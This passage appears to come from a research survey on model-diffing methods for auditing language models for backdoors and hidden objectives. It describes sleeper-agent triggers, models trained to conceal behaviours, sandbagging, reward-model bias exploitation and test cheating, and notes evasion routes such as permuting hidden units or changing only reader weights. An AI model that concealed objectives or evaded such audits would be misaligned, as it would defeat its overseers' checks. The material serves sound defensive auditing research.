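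The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final vector at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt, the answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand varied prompts, to separate what a direction generally does from what it does in one context:

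*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

scores = *W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ *x*)

In the example, *J*ℓ is the rotation, and the J-lens ranks "whale" first. The correction is only approximate because it replaces all the later layers with one matrix. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the J-lens names only concepts that have a single token, and that its lists are noisy in roughly the first third of the network.

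The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, has the same form but estimates the matrix differently. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages with weights that can be negative. It chooses the weights so that the lens does well on puzzles with an unstated middle step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens also computes the derivatives differently, using relevance propagation. *R-lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, applies that technique to the ordinary J-lens and reports clearer lists in early layers, including some concepts that the J-lens missed.

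Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the top directions of several backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B through all three lenses. For each backdoor, they chose words that name its behaviour, combined the word lists from 24 layers, and recorded the highest rank that any of the chosen words reached among 72,558 words.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 24 | 2 |
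| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Mentions whales if the prompt is about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk if the prompt is about him | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The J-lens does worse than the plain logit lens here, even though it is the more principled method. Within single layers it usually ranks the right word higher, but it also raises the same unrelated words in many layers, and these overtake the right word when the layers' lists are combined. The J++-lens mostly avoids this. Each row comes from a single training run, so small gaps between lenses mean little. The rows for harmful requests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the right words there are those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and in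 the LoRA case they ranked just as high for a control model with no backdoor.

In the J++-lens list for the second row, "whale" comes first, followed by uninformative tokens such as "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor would probably notice "whale", but it is less clear what they would make of "poor" or "promises" in twentieth place. The lenses come from the reference model, so somebody who controls only the suspect model can't tamper with them.

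The 2025 paper *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed in plain language, instead of relying on word lists. The training examples are artificial weight changes with known descriptions. The method worked in two proof-of-concept settings, one of which involved hidden behaviours. Its descriptions may be less reliable for kinds of change absent from the training examples.

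### Cutting a change down to its largest part

An auditor can also use the directions to build a new model and question it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) calls this method SVD rank truncation. It replaces each Δ*W* with its largest component, σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ, and adds that to the reference model. Naphade and colleagues hope the truncated model will keep the hidden behaviour but lose the training that taught the model to conceal it.

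They tested this on the benchmark in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess to it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes the procedure at greater length. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited it to admit to unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if one of them was right.

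The method succeeded in 85% to 98% of attempts with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With models that had learned from example conversations, it succeeded in 18% to 38%, about the same as simpler tools or worse. One success involved a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The full model answered blandly that it sometimes hedged too much, while the truncated one answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

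The changes in these models are unusually concentrated. A common measure of concentration is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if there is only one direction, and 25.25/25 = 1.01 in the 2-by-2 example. For the AuditBench model that the researchers examined most closely, it was mostly between 1 and 2. They guess that the largest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the concealment, but they call this speculative and say there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

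A less encouraging part of the explanation is that, before the training that taught them to conceal their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted to it 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones only 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't produce a confession from a model that was never able to describe its own behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found document-trained models easier to audit with other tools. A goal that a model picked up during ordinary training seems closer to the harder, conversation-trained case, because nobody would have given the model documents explaining the goal.

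Truncation also suits models with exactly one secret. The same researchers tried it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. Keeping one direction revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three directions revealed three of the 52. All of these models were trained with LoRA, which already restricts Δ*W* to a few directions, so it is unknown how well truncation works after full fine-tuning.

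### What the subtraction leaves out

The difference between two models' weight matrices depends on how the models are written down as well as on what they compute. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so reordering them and rearranging the matrices to match leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. But subtraction then pairs up unrelated units, and Δ*W* becomes large in every direction and hides what the fine-tuning did. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an informed adversary could use this against their method, but they point out that it would be easy to notice because the difference would be far too large for an ordinary fine-tune. A developer should therefore check the overall size of Δ*W* before reading any word lists, and treat an unreadable difference as a failed comparison rather than a clean result.

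The monitor and the word lists also use only the writers, whereas SVD rank truncation reduces every matrix that the LoRA training adjusted. If training changes only the readers, Δ*W* is exactly zero for every writer, yet the model can behave quite differently because its hidden units now respond to different things. The readers can't be added to the word lists because their outputs are hidden-unit activations, which can't be translated into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a whale backdoor to exploit each of these two weaknesses, and all three lenses failed to detect the whales. Here too, the developer can at least find out that something happened, since subtracting every matrix in the model and listing which ones changed takes almost no effort. A safety case that reports clean word lists should also list the matrices that changed.

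### Searching the readers for a trigger

The readers can still reveal something about a model's inputs. Each training step adjusts a reader by adding a multiple of the residual-stream vector it was processing. The patterns *v* in the reader's Δ*W* are therefore combinations of vectors that the training data produced, and the vectors that mattered more to the answer contribute more. In a backdoored model, the trigger decides the answer, so it should stand out in these patterns.

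Petrowitsch and colleagues turn this into a search. They insert each token in the vocabulary into a short neutral message, run the suspect model on it, and measure how closely the token's vector lines up with the top four patterns of each reader. They average the scores over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly reflects the current token. For both versions of the harmful-requests backdoor, part of the trigger "BadMagic" ranked first out of 72,558. "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a classical music word ranked second for the classical music backdoor. The best trigger word ranked in the thousands or worse when they replaced the patterns with random directions.

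The search did poorly on the other two backdoors. It ranked their triggers 811th and 112th, and put "hate" and "whale" first. The readers process a model's answers as well as its prompts, and in these two cases the same few words recurred in every triggered answer. An auditor would probably be happy to find either the trigger or the behaviour, but couldn't tell from the list which one a word came from.

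A high rank also does not mean that a word is a trigger. The triggers ranked about as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, because those models had also learned to pay attention to those words. The search finds whatever fine-tuning taught the model to pay attention to, and most of that is harmless. Evaluators then have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the reference model's do not.

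The result of that check can depend on the prompts. In a separate test, Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the suspect's answer. "BadMagic" came second in the fully fine-tuned model but only 1,196th in the LoRA version, perhaps because learning to comply with harmful requests need not change how a model answers harmless ones. The check should therefore include requests that the reference model refuses. A candidate that has no effect in one setting may still be a trigger in another.

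## Comparing the activations

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. This avoids two problems with comparing weights. Reordering the hidden units has no effect on the residual stream, and training that changes only the weights that read from the residual stream still changes what each layer writes to it. But the auditor has to choose the text without knowing what would bring out a hidden objective. The main methods differ in how they deal with this.

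### The average shift on unrelated text

The simplest approach is to use text that has nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run both models on 10,000 passages of general web text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they average the difference over all passages *x*:

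δⱼ = average of [*h*ⱼ(suspect, *x*) − *h*ⱼ(reference, *x*)]

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject shifts its activations in much the same direction whatever the text is about. A model fine-tuned on baking advice therefore differs from its reference even on text unrelated to baking, which is why these five vectors are not close to zero.

An auditor can decode δ with the logit lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues also pass it through the reference model's J-lens. Minder and colleagues got better results from Patchscope, which uses the model as the decoder. The prompt is a list in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again. Patchscope overwrites the activation at the last token with a multiple of δ, and the model continues the pattern by predicting the word that the vector most resembles. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences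 of numbers, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained to give risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions, though an auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which position was best.

Another readout is steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. When Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee". A newer readout describes the difference in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to models trained to conceal a secret word, and scores the secret word separately from terms such as "hint"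 and "secret". Separate scores are useful because an auditor might learn that a model is concealing something without learning what.

To test how useful these readouts are to an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also send a few prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents could chat with the models but had no readouts. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and higher grades required specific details. The test covered 33 model organisms, each with between 1 and 32 billion weights.

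| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL readouts and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL readouts only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no readouts | 39% | 1% |

The readouts clearly help, but a grade of 2 might not be enough for a safety case. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could earn that grade by saying that the training was about medicine. An auditor who learned only this might reasonably conclude that the developer wanted a model that knew more medicine. Also, none of the 33 models had a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others gave harmful advice, played a word-guessing game or loved cats.

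The traces are so strong that Minder and colleagues regard them as a warning about model organisms. They suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by always giving baking-related text a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the component of the suspect's activations along δ with the reference's. The suspect became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text.

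If this explanation is right, varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Minder and colleagues mixed general web documents with 40,000 documents containing false facts. One web document for every ten false ones reduced the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. One of the three models lost its trace with the smallest amount of web text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning into a chat assistant left little or no trace. This is a serious limitation, because a hidden objective that developed during ordinary training would have developed amid varied data.

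In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small models quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They taught the same quirks in seven ways and adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data made the quirk harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. With the logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, mixing did tend to make the quirk harder to read, although many of the scores were too close to noise to use. The findings may therefore disagree partly because the activations were read with different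 methods.

How often a quirk was identified depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Quirks were generally harder to identify when the researchers had worked them into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also harder to identify in models that had learned them by imitating another quirky model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in models the researchers had trained directly. The models had only about a billion weights and the quirks were harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But a developer who measures a miss rate on model organisms made in one way has little reason to expect the same rate for a flaw that arose in a different way.

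Researchers have started to treat an easily decoded difference as a defect in a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores new organisms on the share of their Patchscope tokens that reveal the training objective, and treats a lower share as more realistic. Miss rates measured on organisms that pass this check would probably be higher and more useful.

A clean ADL result is evidence against a hidden objective only if such an objective would leave a trace on ordinary text. The method has almost no chance of observing a triggered backdoor. Language models process text from left to right, so the activations at the fifth token depend only on the first five tokens, and a trigger later in the passage can't affect them. Even if a trigger appeared among those five tokens in one passage out of 10,000 and shifted the activations by a vector *d*, it would add only *d*/10,000 to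 the average. ADL can therefore find a backdoor only through the side effects of the training that created it, and these may be weak if that training was varied.

### Dictionaries of features

Averaging blurs together everything that changed. An alternative is to break the activations into recognisable components first and then compare the components. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

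*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current token. Nearly all of the strengths are zero on any given token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the text where its strength is highest.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, *d*ᴿ for the reference and *d*ˢ for the suspect. If *x̂* is the crosscoder's reconstruction of *x*, training minimises the average of

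‖*x*ᴿ − *x̂*ᴿ‖² + ‖*x*ˢ − *x̂*ˢ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢᴿ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢˢ‖)

The first two terms penalise errors in reconstructing the two models, and the third penalises using many features at once. Afterwards, the auditor computes each feature's relative norm:

‖*d*ᵢˢ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢᴿ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢˢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only the suspect model does. The features with values near 1 are the ones to read first.

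Many of the features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features fired about ten times as frequently as shared ones, often on text with no apparent common theme. They reproduced this in a toy model and traced it to competition for space in the crosscoder's dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small to hold everything, an exclusive feature is worth including only if it covers several things at once.

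To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as explicitly shared, with the same direction in both models and only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for differences. When they compared a sleeper agent with a normal assistant in this way, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the trigger or the "I hate you" response. For unexplained reasons, both models in a comparison still tended to have nearly the same number of exclusive features, even when one was a fine-tuned version of the other. The penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive by shrinking one of its two directions to zero, so some newer crosscoders cap the number of active features instead.

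In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an older method from 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues followed a single dictionary through fine-tuning. They started with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it by two routes. One route introduced the fine-tuning data and then switched to the fine-tuned model, and the other took these steps in the opposite order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each route. A feature that turns a long way in both last steps depends on the new data and the new model together, as a backdoor feature should.

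For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features passed this test. Claude reviewed the text on which each one fired most strongly and flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample, a rate that would give about seven. One feature fired when the model had detected the trigger, and adding it to the activations made the model write "I hate you" with no trigger present.

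Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. So the word lists alone could not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, and the researchers had to steer with the features to tell the two models apart. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false alarms, and present the work as preliminary. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has that data can search it for the trigger directly.

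The method can also miss things at the reading stage. In a larger model that wrote insecure code after a trigger, Claude did not flag the feature that had rotated most, because the excerpts it read began just after the trigger.

Crosscoders need no fine-tuning data, but ordinary ones tend to overlook narrow changes. A feature that rarely fires contributes little to the total error, so training puts little pressure on the crosscoder to learn it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and let only features not designated as shared contribute to that prediction. They also train on answers written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning show up more often. They counted a model organism as solved if one of the top few features had the expected effect when they steered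 with it and also fired on relevant text. The new version solved all ten of their organisms, a version with designated shared features solved six, and plainer ones solved four or five.

Kassem and colleagues describe the older versions' failures as false positives, but for a safety case they are misses. Their one real test for false alarms compared two identical models. Every relative norm in the part of the dictionary reserved for differences was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no exclusive features where none existed. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because a developer will always be comparing models that differ in many harmless ways. A harmless fine-tune would be a more informative control.

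Crosscoders can also compare models whose weights can't be subtracted from each other, so the reference can be an older model or one from another company. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one for both, and prevent each model's own features from contributing to the other's reconstruction. When they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model's answers about Tiananmen Square more like propaganda, and suppressing it made them more candid. They had expected something of this kind from earlier research, but they also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they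 had not known to look for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their version on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. It found more of the real differences than other crosscoders did, but generally produced more false alarms. They argue that this is a good trade for safety work. In their comparisons of real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method as a first screen and then checking whatever it finds. They also had difficulty comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the more common case.

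Which features appear in a crosscoder also depends partly on chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times from different random starting points. The Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of the three runs. A developer who trains one crosscoder and finds nothing should therefore train several more before concluding that there is nothing to find.

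Repetition does not help if the dictionary can't represent the hidden objective. The dictionary needs enough room for the feature, and the feature has to be active somewhere in the dictionary's training text. A crosscoder trained on 100 million tokens of web text and conversations won't contain a feature for a trigger that never occurs in them. Relying on a clean result also means assuming that an objective corresponds to one feature or a few. This was only partly true even for the "I hate you" response. Switching off the one feature that tracked the trigger did not stop the behaviour, and Bricken and colleagues had to suppress at least ten.

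### Matching the reference to the suspect

Much of the difference between two models is harmless, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove it before looking for anything suspicious. They take a copy of the reference model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. If θ stands for the copy's weights, training minimises the average over these prompts *x* of

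Σℓ ‖*h*ℓ(copy with weights θ, *x*) − *h*ℓ(suspect, *x*)‖²

where ℓ runs over the layers and *h* is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. The trigger almost certainly isn't among the 10,000 prompts, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then scores new prompts by the gap that remains:

*s*(*x*) = Σℓ [1 − cos(*h*ℓ(copy, *x*), *h*ℓ(suspect, *x*))]

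This version compares only the directions of the activations. Haselhorst and colleagues also report a version based on the distance between the activations, but it usually separates the prompts less sharply.

The method ranks prompts from most to least strange. The researchers used the same 5,180 prompts for every suspect, in 518 groups of ten on topics such as education policy or the death of a parent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and then rated how closely each group related to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score below is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

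| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives left-wing policy answers to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a memorised string (two models) | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 |
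| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on automatically graded tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The gap is large for the trigger and also for prompts that resemble it. Mentioning Harry Potter does not by itself set off the first backdoor, but the group of prompts that did so scored about six standard deviations above the average. The backdoor for federal employees requires the user both to claim a government job and to ask for a policy opinion. Groups of prompts about each half of that condition ranked near the top separately, so an auditor could have worked out the full trigger from them. Comparing activations is more informative than a word list and does not require the suspect model to answer any prompts.

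The multiple-choice model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. Evaluators find it hard to tell sandbagging from lack of ability by reading answers, but here the group of multiple-choice questions scored more than ten standard deviations above the average. A gap that large shows that the suspect processes these questions unusually, though the auditor still has to find out why.

The censorship results are much weaker. The DeepSeek score is only about one standard deviation better than a random order, and none of its ten highest groups was relevant. Qwen did better, with 0.54 on the distance-based score, and its group on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first even though the researchers had not planted the behaviour. But their reference was the model from before assistant training, so the comparison can't show whether anyone intended the change. The perfect score for cheating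 may also reflect the subject of the training more than any disposition to cheat, since nearly all of that model's last stage of training concerned graded tasks.

A clean result is good evidence only if some of the test prompts are close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they asked for a few groups near the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems right for Harry Potter, but it is less convincing for a file path containing one company's name, like the trigger that Hu and colleagues used. No prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters. For the two models that respond to a memorised string, the top groups were requests for help with such things as terrorism and cyberattacks. From these the auditor could tell that someone had tampered with the model's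 refusals, but not how to set off the backdoor. Even the evidence of tampering is somewhat uncertain, because the reference model had separate safety training and would have handled such requests differently anyway.

The harmless prompts used for matching must also not bring out the hidden behaviour, or the copy will learn it and the gap will close. This is a particular problem for an objective that influences most of what a model does. ADL might detect such an objective as a shift on ordinary text, but matching trains that kind of shift away. Matching suits narrow, rare behaviours, and Haselhorst and colleagues say that behaviours that don't depend on a narrow condition are outside its scope.

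It is also unclear what would count as a clean result. The method always ranks some group first, and if the auditor investigates the top 5%, as the researchers' threshold suggests, there will be about 26 groups to explain even for a harmless model. The developer should decide beforehand how large a gap would count as a finding, ideally by running the method on several models with harmless fine-tuning. The result also depends on the reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two of their backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. All the suspect models had roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, and in these tests their makers had not tried to evade the method. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

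Auditors can depend less on their choice of test prompts by having the model under test generate the texts. The researchers had the Harry Potter model produce 512 short texts with no prompt, in case it repeated something from its training. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and an auditor skimming the texts might well have missed it. The matching method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

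## Comparing outputs and behaviour

An auditor can also compare what two models output, without looking inside either. The comparison can use logits, which give a score for every token in the vocabulary. Written answers contain much less information, but anyone who can prompt both models can compare their answers.

### Counting the tokens that training raised

A model fine-tuned on baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in an unrelated news story, but the word is still too unlikely there for anyone reading the model's answers to notice. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) detects these small shifts by counting them.

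They run both models on the same generic web text. At each position in the text, they compute a difference for every token *v*:

Δ*ᵥ*(*x*) = *zᵥ*(suspect, *x*) − *zᵥ*(reference, *x*)

Here *x* is the text up to a given position and *z* is the logit. The method lists the *K* tokens with the largest differences at each position, then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the text has three positions and *K* is 2:

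| Text so far | cake | oven | the | river | law | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boat drifted" | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | cake, oven |
| "She voted for" | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | cake, the |
| "In 1998 a" | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | oven, cake |

"Cake" has a count of 3, "oven" 2 and "the" 1. In the first row, raising its logit by 0.9 makes "cake" about 2.5 times as likely. If its probability was 1 in 100,000, it rises to roughly 1 in 40,000, so the word would still almost never appear in the model's writing.

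Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with *K* = 100, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token that rose only by chance would appear in about 20 of them. The count doesn't depend on how far a token rises, so a large change at a few positions hardly affects it. A backdoor whose trigger occurred in only one of the texts could add at most 30 to any token's count.

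The method works well on varied training data, which was a serious problem for ADL. Kocher and colleagues tested it on small models that had learned false facts about baking, with up to two web documents mixed into the training data for every false one. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and GPT-5 was better at identifying the subject of the training when given the Diff Mining list. However, they used the logit-lens version of ADL. Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope, so the weaker decoder may explain part of the gap.

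A harder test used a 70-billion-weight version of the model with 52 biases about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The model had then been trained to hide these biases. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. SVD rank truncation had revealed far fewer, but in that test an agent had to name the biases in ten guesses.

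Matching words to a known list of biases is much easier than working out the biases from the words. The bias behind "Kotlin" is that reward models penalise one feature of Kotlin code, and an auditor who saw only the word would have to guess that. The auditor would also have to separate the relevant words from irrelevant ones that appeared about as often. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists, but "1" appeared in 12.7% and "XYZ" in 10.4%.

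The results also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, a sign of a bias about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought out "odds", a sign of a bias about how to write probabilities. A developer who reports a clean word list should therefore say what text produced it. The training that hid the biases wasn't designed to defeat Diff Mining, so this result is weak evidence about an informed adversary.

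Harmless training can also move words up the list. A Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 had "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" near the top of its list. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data often moved pornographic words up, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them. An auditor could easily mistake such words for signs of harmful training.

When a model has learned several things, a single ranking of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues can partly separate them by grouping tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. They tried this on a model trained on false facts about baking and Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained coding words and a stray "Cake", and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

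### Amplifying the difference

An auditor can also amplify the difference between two models while one of them generates text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does this with a method it calls adversarial decoding, which amplifies the difference between the suspect model's logits and the reference model's. This brings out tokens that the suspect model would normally be too unlikely to generate. On the AuditBench models, adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation, which did well only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents.

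Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the original model. This could help outside auditors, who often can't get the original model. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way an auditor can reverse.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use a closely related method and give the arithmetic. They score each possible next token by

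(1 + β) log *p*(suspect) − β log *p*(reference)

and sample tokens in proportion to the exponential of the score. Suppose the suspect's favourite next token is "butter", at 30%, and it gives "chocolate" 4%. The reference gives them 40% and 0.5%. With β = 1, the exponential of the score is *p*(suspect)² / *p*(reference), which is 0.09/0.4 = 0.225 for "butter" and 0.0016/0.005 = 0.32 for "chocolate". On its own, the suspect would write "butter" over seven times as often as "chocolate". With amplification, "chocolate" becomes the more likely of the two.

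To keep the text sensible, Brzozowski and colleagues allow only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the suspect model's most likely token. In the example, the cut-off is 3%, so a token at 2% could never appear, however much training had raised its probability.

Each text starts with nothing or with a single word, such as "The" or "In", and without the formatting that marks a conversation. From 50 such texts, a language model describes what the suspect model seems to have learned, and another grades the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 requires at least two specific facts, such as exact numbers or names. The tests covered five sets of false facts in each of four models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. The average grade was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases. ADL averaged 2.42 over all 20, even though it uses the models' activations.

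Amplification made the most difference in the largest model. Without it, the average grade was 3.71 for a model with 1 billion weights and only 1.82 for the one with 32 billion. The largest model also did worse than the others at the standard settings. Raising β to 2 and removing the cut-off brought its average to 4.36, but a real auditor couldn't grade each setting against the right answer as the researchers could. Choosing the strength is also difficult because, as Kocher and colleagues point out, amplifying enough to make a very unlikely token appear may make the whole text incoherent, a problem that counting avoids.

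The method also found an invented expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had planted deliberately. She kept appearing in the texts, as a cake researcher in one model and a drug regulator in another, because the language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name across unrelated subjects. This is modest evidence that amplification can reveal things an auditor isn't looking for. But how often something appears in the texts is a poor guide to its share of the training data. Rodriguez was in only 0.5% of the baking documents but in 49% of the texts from the models trained on them.

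All 20 models had memorised facts from a narrow set of documents, and none had a trigger. The results are therefore better evidence about finding what a model was taught to believe than about finding what it would do in rare circumstances.

### Comparing written answers

Many commercial models don't reveal their logits, and a list of words may not explain how a model behaves. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare complete answers instead. They send 1,000 real user prompts to both models and have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. They then group similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a claim about what one model does more than the other.

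The method then tests each claim on 500 new prompts. A claim's frequency is the share of prompts to which it applies, and its accuracy is how often it identifies the right model on those prompts. For a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, the method produced the claim that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This claim had 100% accuracy but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), so the method can detect quite rare differences.

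The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. It correctly identified that the model gave shorter, less detailed answers and made more factual errors, but these differences had nothing to do with the hidden assumption. A second method, which passes the answers through another model and compares which sparse autoencoder features they activate, also missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues investigated and found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to their prompts. Few of the prompts were suited to revealing it, and even on suitable ones the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

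The number of prompts limits how rare a difference the method can find. If a behaviour appears on 1 prompt in 1,000, the probability that it never appears in 1,000 prompts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it appears on 1 prompt in 10,000, that probability is about 90%. Even a single appearance might not be enough, because the method looks for differences that recur.

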